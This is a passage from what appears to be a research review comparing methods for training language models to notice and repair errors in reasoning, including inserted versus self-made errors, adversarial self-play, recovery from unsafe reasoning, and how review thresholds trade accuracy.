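Qwen2.5 sometimes announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong line again. Wu and colleagues report that it did this in 25% of the cases where it failed to repair a sibling's multiplication error. It failed in 60% of all cases, so these repeats make up 15% of the total. It noticed the error without repairing it in 38% of all cases, so it repeated the original line in about two fifths of those. This doesn't fit their claim elsewhere in the paper that a model that notices an error without fixing it almost always repeats it.

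Their hypothesis that models solve and verify in separate circuits is based on this behaviour, but the training examples could have encouraged it. After an inserted error, the correct next line is usually what the model would have written without the error. The model can therefore do well in training by announcing a mistake and then writing its usual answer. This doesn't correct the model's own mistakes, because its usual answer is then the mistake itself.

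This would also explain why repair rates barely changed when Wu and colleagues sampled the models' replies at higher temperatures, which makes less likely tokens more common. In experiments by Tyen and colleagues, PaLM 2 also often wrote the same faulty steps again.

### Do the inserted mistakes match the real ones?

To test whether the inserted errors were realistic, Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions with multiplication errors from each sibling model. They went back to the point just before each error and drew 10,000 possible errors from their program. These included the exact line the sibling had written 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama. The program also gave many of the real errors a high probability. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, that probability was above 15%.

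Wu and colleagues conclude that covering the right kinds of errors isn't enough, because a model's own errors depend on the context in which it makes them. They see this as one reason reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts works better.

The coverage test shows that the program can produce the same wrong line as the sibling once someone has chosen the step. But during training the program chose steps at random, whereas a model makes its errors on steps it finds hard. As in the example with 1,000 steps, this difference alone could lower the share of the sibling's errors that the model notices. Inserting the program's errors at the steps where the sibling went wrong would test this.

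Hard problems alone can't explain the drop. Llama's sibling solved only 2% of the multiplications, so its errors came from nearly every problem, yet the gap between inserted and sibling errors was more than 40 points. Hard steps within each problem could still explain the drop.

The coverage test also provides no evidence about Sudoku, where Qwen2.5's recognition fell furthest. Half of the inserted Sudoku errors were illegal moves, and the other half were guesses in cells where more than one number was still possible. By that definition, a guess is an error even if the number is right. If the siblings' errors included many correct guesses, the 8% figure would partly reflect a failure to object to correct numbers.

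The sibling's errors are also not quite the tested model's own. They might be easier to notice, since the tested model might not make all of them. The accuracy scores avoid this problem because they depend on errors the model really makes, but they leave Qwen2.5 little room to improve on multiplication. Its sibling already solved 92% of the problems. If Qwen2.5 made errors just as often and repaired 40% of them, its accuracy would rise by only about 3 points, so a small gain doesn't show that it failed to learn.

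The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can produce high scores on inserted errors without similar scores on real ones. It is weaker evidence about the cause, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have done better, because Wu and colleagues didn't train a model that way. All three models were also very small.

The result is compatible with Tsui's finding that fine-tuning on correction traces reduced the blind spot by 76%, because he measured the reduction on inserted errors. Wu and colleagues also got good results on inserted errors, and the problem appeared only when they moved on to a model's own mistakes.

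### Training on own errors, then facing someone else's

Abbasloo and Cheng provide some evidence on transfer in the other direction. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, so the models practised revising their own answers. They then gave each model a question, an answer from the original version of that model, and an argument against that answer, usually written by another model. The model had to judge the argument before giving its final answer.

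The table shows how often each model kept a right answer when the argument was wrong, and how often it gave up a wrong answer when the argument was right. It also includes Self-Disagreement, the paper's own method.

| Model | Training | Kept right answers | Gave up wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% |
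| Gemma-2 9B | None | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% |

SCoRe made Qwen slightly worse at keeping a right answer and Gemma somewhat better. Practice at revising its own answers evidently does little to help a model resist a bad argument, which isn't surprising, because SCoRe's training contains no arguments to resist.

In Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, and then decides whether that case is right. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and correct decisions. Although the model practised only on arguments it wrote itself, it became much better at resisting faulty arguments from others. It also became more reluctant to accept good arguments, but the average of the two percentages, faulty arguments resisted and good arguments accepted, still rose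 for both models. The task the model practised seems to have mattered more than who wrote the faulty reasoning. But these arguments are openly presented as objections, so the result may not apply to a false step inserted into a model's chain of thought.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents recover from mistakes in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg. A program with full knowledge of the simulated house can identify mistakes precisely by calculating the smallest number of actions still needed to finish the task. A pivotal mistake is an action that increases this number or makes the task impossible.

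Three Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters failed 262 tasks in all, and 155 of those failures contained a pivotal mistake. He and colleagues went back to the first pivotal mistake in each of the 8B model's 72 such failures and tried different ways of continuing.

| What the experimenters changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| Let the model choose again at the mistake | 7% |
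| Replaced the mistake with the best action | 59% |
| Kept the mistake, but forced the best action on the next two turns | 58% |

Letting the model choose again didn't help, so these errors were mostly systematic rather than random. Most were recoverable, since two good actions after the mistake worked as well as preventing it, but the 8B model didn't find those actions.

Training a model on its own attempts may not be enough to teach it to correct its mistakes. He and colleagues tried on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores each token of the model's own attempts. The typical probability of the mistaken action fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the best action stayed below 1% at every pivotal mistake. At that rate, a batch of eight attempts would usually not include the best action, so reinforcement learning could not reward it.

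The PivotOPD method has a teacher model name a better action at the student's mistake and good actions for the turns after it. A copy of the student receives each action as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The student then learns from this without seeing the hint. It thus practises recovering from situations its own mistakes created, even if it would almost never have recovered by itself.

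He and colleagues measured recovery by starting each trained version of the 8B model from the point right after each of the 72 mistakes, eight times per mistake.

| Training | Recovered, of 576 |
|---|---|
| None | 48 (8.3%) |
| On-policy distillation | 117 (20.3%) |
| PivotOPD, prevention only | 264 (45.8%) |
| PivotOPD, prevention and recovery | 419 (72.7%) |

Teaching the model only to avoid mistakes increased its recoveries more than fivefold, so some of what looks like skill at recovery is probably skill at the task. Explicit practice at recovery added another 27 points. Compared with the untrained model, the full method improved recovery on 60 of the 72 mistakes and worsened it on none.

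However, only the untrained model was continuing from its own mistakes. The trained models were continuing from an earlier version's mistakes, which they might no longer make. Kumar and colleagues found that a model can get better at correcting an earlier version's errors while getting worse at correcting its current ones, so overall task success is a safer measure. By that measure, the benefit of recovery practice varied. On held-out test tasks, a 1.7B model completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the full method and 72.5% with stronger prevention training alone. On validation tasks, adding recovery practice raised the same model's best score by 5.4 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on answering questions with a search engine and 21.5 on WebShop, a simulated online store. Those gains may be somewhat inflated, since He and colleagues used the same validation tasks to choose the amount of recovery practice.

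### What survives of faulty examples

Wu and colleagues excluded the wrong steps from the loss so that their models wouldn't learn to make them. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, instead fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to imitate faulty solutions to GSM8K problems, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on the correct answers.

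Misra and colleagues based the inserted mistakes on ones the model had made in a trial run, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program inserted one mistake into each faulty solution and usually carried the wrong result through to the end. In some versions, only the reasoning or only the final answer was wrong. They varied the type of mistake, its position and the share of faulty solutions, which gave 360 set-ups, and added one with only clean solutions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

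After fine-tuning, the model solved 43.6% of the problems when all of its examples were clean and 13.8% on average when all of them were faulty. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 60% either way, and even the worst set-up scored only 1.8 points below the clean one. The correlation between the model's scores before and after reinforcement learning was close to zero.

The format of the examples seems to have mattered more than their reasoning. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning brought the model to only 35.0%. Its solutions were badly formatted, which lowered its score because the scoring accepts only answers in a fixed format. Fine-tuning on eight short examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the final score to 69.3%, while eight examples with correct sums gave 60.9%. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so this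 difference may be chance variation between runs. The same could be true of the wrong sums' apparent advantage over the full set of clean solutions (60.7%).

These examples contained mistakes but no corrections, so the experiment shows that a model can unlearn faulty reasoning but doesn't show whether it learns to catch it. The final scores would be the same whether the model had stopped making the errors or started fixing them. Still, if reinforcement learning can erase the effects of training entirely on faulty examples, it might also erase much of what a model learns from inserted mistakes and scripted corrections, unless those corrections help it earn the reward.

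## Reinforcement learning that starts from corrupted reasoning

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever helps a model earn its reward, so a developer can train a model to correct mistakes by making the reward depend on correcting them. The training program starts the model's reasoning with a faulty partial solution, and the model continues from there. The model earns the reward only if it still reaches the right answer, and training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote. The model can point out the error, fix it without comment, or start the problem over.

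### Why learning can stall

Most methods of this kind use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ. The update then depends on how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (std + ε)

Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. For a group of 16 attempts, the advantages are:

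| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If no attempt recovers, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that recovers with probability p produces at least one success in a group of G attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For p = 1% and G = 16, that probability is only 15%, so most of the computation is wasted. The model also learns nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeds.

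On average, the strength of the update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate, so it is largest when the model succeeds half the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) brings the success rate closer to half on problems the model can't yet solve by giving it the correct opening of a solution. Because a faulty opening makes an easy problem harder, training on faulty openings may improve a model's scores just by providing problems of a useful difficulty, even if the model learns nothing about correcting errors.

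### One model as polluter and solver

In GASP, short for Guided Adversarial Self-Play, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues have a single model both write the corruptions and recover from them. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a correct solution to a MATH problem that it solved in four out of four tries before training.
2. The program cuts the solution at the start, or 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, and takes out the next tenth or so.
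3. The model, now with instructions to act as a "polluter", edits this passage so that it still reads naturally but contains a false mathematical statement.
4. The same model, with its normal instructions, continues from the edited passage to a final answer.
5. The solver scores 1 if the answer is right, and the polluter scores 1 if it is wrong.

The program alternates between five solver updates and five polluter updates. The solver's own network writes the corruptions, but they are still inserted errors because the polluter is trained to produce errors.

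Li and colleagues also train the model to imitate its own repairs. The model sees the original and edited passages side by side and writes a repair of one to four sentences. Training then makes that repair more likely when the model sees only the edited passage. For Qwen3-8B, GASP without any repairs raised recovery from 14.7% to 44.4%. Imitating GPT-5's repairs raised it to 66.9%, and imitating the model's own repairs raised it to 98.7%.

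Li and colleagues attribute this to the untrained model recovering so rarely that most groups contain no success. Their own numbers make this doubtful. They sampled 64 attempts per group, and even their weakest model recovered 12.4% of the time before training. If that rate applied to every problem, only about 1 group in 5,000 would contain no success. Learning could still stall if the recoveries came from a small share of the problems, or if the polluter's corruptions on MATH did more damage than the ones in the test.

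They also try to prove that a model benefits more from its own repairs than from a teacher's. They argue that the gain from imitating a repair w should be roughly proportional to π(w | s), the probability that the model writes w after the corrupted text s. A model's own repairs are more probable than GPT-5's, so they should help more. But this counts only the benefit of later writing exactly the same words. A repair of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.00000002, which makes that benefit negligible. Most of the gain must come from making similar repairs more likely, an effect they assume is small. The model's own repairs did work better, but the proof doesn't explain why.

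Learning to imitate corrections doesn't always help a model recover from faulty reasoning. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and 8B on corrections to faulty partial solutions, written by a teacher that could see the solution. The models got better at predicting such corrections, even on new questions. But when they started from a faulty opening, they reached the right answer less often than versions trained without the corrections. This was a pilot with only about a hundred questions per model, and the correction training didn't reward recovery.

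Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, had more success with imitation alone. They collected real failures by agents that operate a computer and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from them, with hints about the error. They kept the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints and trained the model on them, using a teacher's continuations where the model had not succeeded. On new failures, the share of errors the model detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Their training set had 8,577 recoveries, and its size may explain some of their greater success.

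Recovery also depends on the polluter used in training. On all GSM8K questions, including those the model doesn't reliably solve, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered 78.5% of the time after full GASP training, 30.8% when the polluter didn't learn, and 74.2% when GPT-5 was the polluter. GPT-5 doesn't learn during the training either, so the quality of the corruptions seems to matter more than whether the polluter adapts to the solver. However, GPT-5 also wrote the corruptions for the test, which may have favoured the version trained on its edits.

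### Near-perfect recovery, few corrected answers

GASP had very different effects on inserted errors and on the models' own. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Model | Recovery from GPT-5's corruptions | Diagnosis of given solutions | First answers right | Own wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 → 95.6 | 12.1 → 87.4 | 58.7 → 70.3 | 0.2 → 6.1 |
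| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 → 98.6 | 13.8 → 90.2 | 67.9 → 72.4 | 0.2 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 → 98.2 | 15.4 → 92.8 | 77.2 → 82.9 | 2.3 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 → 98.7 | 18.2 → 95.1 | 84.9 → 93.7 | 4.2 → 10.7 |

For diagnosis, a model has to name the first wrong step in a solution and explain the mistake. In the last column, the model sees its own wrong solution with the label "incorrect", finds the mistake and writes a new solution. This tests location and repair but not detection, because the prompt has already told the model that the solution is wrong. (The starting recovery rates are the unusually low ones that conflict with other studies, so the gains in the first column may be inflated.)

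One reading is that learning to reject false statements edited into good reasoning did little to help the models with mistakes that followed from their own understanding of the problem.

The other reading is that the models could now correct both kinds of error, and that most of their remaining failures were on problems they couldn't solve. Li and colleagues measured recovery and diagnosis on problems the model had solved in all four attempts, but measured correction only on questions it had just got wrong.

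Their results on the full benchmarks support the second reading. When they included problems that the models didn't reliably solve, the trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B diagnosed 43.7% of the given solutions, down from 87.4%, and Qwen3-8B diagnosed 72.7%, down from 95.1%. The trained models were therefore much worse at finding errors in solutions to problems they didn't reliably solve, even when the errors weren't their own.

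In another experiment, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*) had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempt each of 7,500 MATH problems 128 times. It solved 4,602 of them (61%) at least 121 times, and those problems can account for at most 9% of its wrong answers. GASP trains mostly on problems like these, while nearly all of the model's own failures come from the rest.

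Difficulty may not fully explain the results, because the initial correction rates are suspiciously low. If Li and colleagues used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B corrected about 1 of its 545 wrong answers. A small model should fix more than that by luck if it tried again. The prompt also gave conflicting instructions about whether to put the final answer in tags or in a box, so the scoring may have rejected some correct answers. If so, some of the improvement after training could be better formatting.

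The set of failed questions also changes during training. Qwen3-8B failed 15.1% of the questions (about 199) before training and 6.3% (about 83) afterwards. The share of these failures it corrected rose from 4.2% to 10.7%, but the number of corrected answers hardly changed, from about 8 to about 9. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shows a clearer gain, from about 1 corrected answer to about 24.

The questions that Qwen3-8B still failed after training were probably harder than the ones it had learned to answer, so 10.7% may understate its improvement. Testing both the original and trained versions on the original's wrong solutions would keep the questions the same. But the trained version would then be correcting an earlier model's errors, which Kumar and colleagues found can be easier to correct than the model's current ones.

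Some transfer may also be hidden in the improved accuracy of first answers. The trained Qwen3-8B got only 6.3% of all questions wrong on its first attempt, so it must have correctly answered at least 58% of those the original got wrong. It may have caught the old mistakes while writing, so they never reached the correction test, or it may just have become better at solving problems or finishing within the length limit. Training a version on the same problems without corruptions would have helped separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't do this.

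So the contrast between 98.7% and 10.7% is weak evidence that the two skills are separate. But it shows that a model can recover from almost all inserted errors and still be able to fix very few of the errors that remain in its own answers.

### Practising on the model's own rare failures

Kim and colleagues start from the model's own errors. They took the 2,147 MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got right in 121 to 127 of its 128 attempts, and chose one wrong attempt for each. They cut off each wrong attempt at the point from which the model recovered about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from there, rewarding it for reaching the right answer.

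Reinforcement learning with faulty openings raised the model's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the faulty openings raised it only to 40.7%. But training on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, so most of the gain could come from using problems of a useful difficulty.

The two kinds of training do differ on a separate test of recovery. Kim and colleagues took 131 problems that every version of the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Each version continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong attempts, and then from the first 30% of one of its right ones. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

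| Version | No opening | Opening of a wrong attempt | Opening of a right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained on medium problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Trained on own failures | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

A wrong opening lowered the original model's accuracy by 12.0 points, but it lowered the accuracy of the model trained on its own failures by only 6.5. The drop was 16.9 points after training on medium problems, even though that training improved accuracy almost as much as training on failures did. Better problem solving alone therefore does not explain the better recovery.

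But the model trained on its own failures also gained less from a correct opening, 12.1 points compared with the original model's 20.0. It seems to have become less dependent on what it had already written, whether correct or incorrect. If half the openings were correct and half incorrect, it would score 56.2% and the original model 54.3%. That 1.9-point lead is smaller than its 3.1-point lead without any opening, so there is no sign that it became better at telling good reasoning from bad.

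The comparison isn't exact, because each version continued from its own attempts. The trained model's errors might come later in its wrong attempts than the original's do, so the first 30% would do less harm. Kim and colleagues also didn't test inserted errors, so the experiment can't show whether practice on a model's own errors helps with inserted ones.

Training on the same set of faulty openings eventually stopped helping, and accuracy did not rise above 44.5%. When Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the improved model and trained on those, accuracy reached 45.0%. The difference is small, but we would expect it if a model stops making its old errors as it improves.

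### Borrowing errors from a weaker model

A developer could use another model's mistakes instead of repeatedly collecting new failures. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base to continue from wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much weaker model. For each problem, the program adjusted how much of the wrong solution to show, up to half, so that the trained model recovered about 75% of the time.

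In one problem, a school has between 150 and 200 students, and when one is absent, the rest can be divided equally into six sections. The task is to find the sum of all possible enrolments. The weak model tried numbers one at a time, claimed that 103 lies between 150 and 200, and ended with 193 + 199 = 392. The trained model wrote "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", found all nine possible numbers and added them to get 1,575. It recovered by solving the problem again, without identifying a specific mistake in the text before it.

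Xu and colleagues also compared different sources of faulty openings for the 4B model. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 39.6% after ordinary GRPO and 42.2% after training on the weak model's errors. It reached 40.7% with its own errors from before training and 40.5% with random tokens. They don't report the spread across training runs, so chance could account for some of these differences.

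They also tracked how much each kind of opening lowered the model's accuracy during training, using the first fifth of a wrong solution as the opening. The table shows the loss in percentage points.

| Opening | Average over 1,200 steps | Last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own errors from before training | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| The weak model's errors | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Random tokens | 1.9 | 0.6 |

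The model's own errors did the most damage on average, as one would expect if it still had the misunderstandings that caused them. But the two models fail on different problems, so the two sets of errors may have come from different problems. By the end of training, the model's old errors had mostly stopped harming its performance, while the weak model's errors still did some harm.

Xu and colleagues conclude that training on another model's errors works better than training on the model's own. But they took the model's own errors from a fixed, older set, and a set updated during training might have worked better. They also measured only accuracy on ordinary tasks. The method improved that accuracy, including an agent's accuracy on new ALFWorld tasks, which rose from 79.9% to 88.1%. These gains don't show how much better the models became at correcting inserted errors or their own.

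### Fixed and refreshed starting points

Research on unsafe reasoning compares fixed and refreshed errors more directly. Here, a model recovers if it starts to reason towards helping with a harmful request but ends with a safe response. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover from unsafe reasoning that another model had written. Their method, RECAP, also made the models safer on prompts without inserted reasoning.

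*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the trained model's own unsafe reasoning. A separate program monitors the model's reasoning during training and cuts it off at the first unsafe point. The model later practises continuing from these partial chains of reasoning, and new ones replace the oldest so that the collection reflects its current behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by starting each model from the first 500 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

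| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.8 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

Self-ReSET did much better than RECAP, but not necessarily because the errors were the model's own. In Zhang and colleagues' reproduction of RECAP, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote the unsafe openings. For that model, both methods used its own reasoning, and the main difference between their examples was whether they were fixed or refreshed. If authorship explained the advantage, the gap should have been smallest for that model, but it was 25 points, compared with 20 for the Llama model and 42 for Qwen3-8B.

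Refreshing the examples is a more likely explanation, and it fits the findings of Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. But the methods also differ in where they cut the reasoning and how often the model practises from it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing either.

Practice on a model's own reasoning also helped with reasoning from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used prompts containing deceptive reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 that disguised a harmful request as harmless. R1-Distill-Llama-8B responded safely to none of these prompts before training, 10.5% after RECAP and 37% after Self-ReSET. A model can respond safely without finding a false step, so this benefit may not carry over to mathematics.

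### Transfer across training methods

The table shows these results alongside two from the previous section, for SCoRe and for Wu and colleagues' scripted corrections. The studies used different tests, so only the numbers for RECAP and Self-ReSET can be compared across rows. An arrow shows the change from before to after training.

| Method and model | Source of errors in training | Inserted or other models' errors | Own errors |
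|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted corrections, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Wu and colleagues) | A program | 99% repaired after training | 40% repaired after training (a sibling model's errors) |
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro | The model itself | 47.3% → 60.6% repaired | 17% → 32% repaired |
| GASP, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (Li and colleagues) | The same model as polluter | 12.4% → 95.6% recovered | 0.2% → 6.1% corrected |
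| GASP, Qwen3-8B (Li and colleagues) | The same model as polluter | 14.7% → 98.7% recovered | 4.2% → 10.7% corrected |
| Failure-prefix conditioning, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (Kim and colleagues) | The model itself | Not tested | Loss from a wrong opening: 12.0 → 6.5 points |
| DenoiseRL, Qwen3-4B-Base (Xu and colleagues) | A weaker model | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| RECAP, R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reproduction by Zhang and colleagues) | Another model, fixed | 0% → 10.5% safe | 9.8% → 45.5% safe |
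| Self-ReSET, R1-Distill-Llama-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | The model itself, refreshed | 0% → 37% safe | 9.8% → 65.0% safe |

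## When more doubt costs accuracy

In much of this training, every attempt starts from an opening that contains an error, so a model can earn more reward just by becoming quicker to doubt earlier steps. In ordinary use, most steps are right, and the same habit can reduce accuracy. The model that Kim and colleagues trained on its own failures, for instance, also benefited less from correct openings.

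A score for correcting errors reflects both how well a model tells right steps from wrong ones and how readily it revises.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. It assumes that each step gives the checker some amount of evidence of an error, more on average if the step is wrong, and that the checker objects when the evidence passes a threshold. Objecting to a wrong step is a hit, and objecting to a right one is a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

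d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity is d′, the measure Kumaran and colleagues used, and z is again a position on the normal distribution. The threshold, c, is positive for a checker that seldom objects and negative for one that objects readily. Both formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong steps.

Here are two imaginary models with equal sensitivity.

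| | Trusting model | Suspicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps it objects to (H) | 57.9% | 96.4% |
| Right steps it objects to (F) | 3.6% | 42.1% |
| d′ | 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 |
| c | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Judged correctly if every step is wrong | 58% | 96% |
| Judged correctly if half the steps are wrong | 77% | 77% |
| Judged correctly if 1 step in 20 is wrong | 94% | 60% |

The suspicious model looks far better at catching errors on a test that contains only errors, such as Tsui's benchmark, but it would be close to useless on ordinary reasoning.

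Real models differ in this way too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that decide whether a question needs a software tool. Their balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool and the other calls it most of the time.

### When a review pays

Suppose that a model gets a share a of its answers right and then reviews all of them. If it repairs a share r of the wrong answers and breaks a share f of the right ones, repairs add (1 − a)r to its accuracy and breakages subtract af:

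change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · f

Review lowers accuracy when f, the share of right answers it makes wrong, exceeds r(1 − a)/a, where a is the accuracy before review and r is the share of errors it repairs. For a model that is right 90% of the time and repairs 30% of its errors, that limit is 0.3 × 0.1/0.9, or about 3.3%. If someone has corrupted half the material, so that a is 0.5, the limit at the same repair rate is 30%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at 95% accuracy, even a model that repairs every error loses accuracy if it makes more than one right answer in 19 wrong.

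*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often open-weight models repaired wrong answers and broke right ones on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Llama 3.1 70B started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones. It repaired 35.0% of the wrong ones and broke 5.4% of the right ones. Its repairs could offset a break rate of at most 4.2%, so it ended with 37 fewer right answers. OLMo 3.1 32B repaired 20.7% of its wrong answers but broke only 1.4% of its right ones, and it ended with 56 more right answers.

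On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always repairs it, so r and f are also the hit rate and the false alarm rate. They give a d′ of 1.2 for Llama and 1.4 for OLMo, with thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5. OLMo is slightly more sensitive, but the two models differ mostly because OLMo revises less readily. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on BoolQ.

His largest gain on GSM8K is less informative. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after review, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured 71.0% for the older Llama 3 8B before any review. Many of the first answers probably failed for a reason other than arithmetic, such as their format, and the second attempt may have fixed that.

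The change is zero when a = r/(r + f), which is the break-even accuracy. If r = 30% and f = 10%, a review helps any model that starts below 75% and hurts any that starts above it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that repeated reviews bring accuracy to this level from any starting point, as long as r and f stay the same from round to round.

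The best threshold therefore depends on how much of the material is wrong. If a model repairs the wrong answers it objects to as often as it breaks the right ones, accuracy is highest when

c = ln(a / (1 − a)) / d′

For a checker with a d′ of 2 and material that is 90% right, this gives a threshold of 1.1. The checker should then catch 46% of the errors and raise false alarms on 1.8% of the right answers. If half the material is wrong, the best threshold is 0, and the checker should catch 84% of the errors and raise false alarms on 16% of the right answers.

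So a model with one well-adjusted checker could miss more than half of its own errors and still catch most errors in reasoning that somebody may have tampered with. Moving the checker's threshold to suit one of these cases makes the model worse at the other. The two abilities can therefore trade off without being separate skills.

### Flawed advice that may still be right

A test of doubt should therefore include cases where doubting is a mistake. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from a problem in computer engineering. Engineers use simulators to predict which system design will run fastest. Every simulator simplifies the system, and a simplification may or may not change which design comes out best.

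The researchers took a simulator of the machines that run language models and inserted one flaw at a time. One flaw gave each pair of processors its own network link, when the processors actually share one. The researchers then looked for pairs of workloads for which the flawed simulator recommended the same design, but the original simulator recommended that design for only one. The flaw is therefore present in both cases, but the recommendation is sound for one workload and unsound for the other. They found 29 such pairs. Each of 13 commercial models attempted every problem three times, so each model made 87 attempts on sound recommendations and 87 on unsound ones.

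The models chose among four designs and could read the simulator's code, settings and predictions. The first request didn't mention flaws. In a second request, the models had to review their choices and name any flaw that mattered, without being told whether they had chosen correctly.

If U is accuracy on problems with a sound recommendation and O is accuracy on those with an unsound one, the two measures are

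judgement = (U + O) / 2

disposition = (U − O) / 2

A model that always follows the simulator scores 50 for judgement and +50 for disposition. A negative disposition means a model does better when the recommendation is unsound.

With the original simulator, 12 of the 13 models scored at least 97 for judgement, and with no simulator they scored between 20 and 37, when guessing would score 25. Their scores differed more with the flawed simulator. The table shows what the review changed for seven of the models.

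| Model | Choices corrected | Choices broken | Judgement | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 1 | 88 → 95 | −11 → −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 1 | 79 → 86 | −13 → −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21 | 2 | 55 → 66 | +39 → +29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 10 | 51 → 63 | +48 → +24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 15 | 51 → 52 | +49 → +30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 23 | 9 | 59 → 67 | +18 → +10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 4 | 54 → 63 | +32 → +18 |

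GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra at first followed the simulator almost every time, and the review made both more sceptical. This helped Sol, which corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong. Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong. After the review, Terra rejected about 26% of the unsound recommendations and 17% of the sound ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

These results also depend on half the recommendations being unsound. If nine in ten had been sound and each model had behaved the same way on each kind, the review would have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 89% to 83% and Terra's from 90% to 77%.

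GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol started out too suspicious. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 30 of the 87 sound recommendations at first and 18 after the review. If only its threshold had moved, that change should have cost it about 7 of its 80 right choices on the unsound ones. It lost none and gained one, so the review probably improved its sensitivity. (With three attempts at each of 29 problems, the attempts aren't independent, and these counts are less certain than they look.)

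About a quarter of the responses that correctly named the flaw still chose the wrong design. Even GPT-6 Astra, which named it every time, rejected seven sound recommendations.

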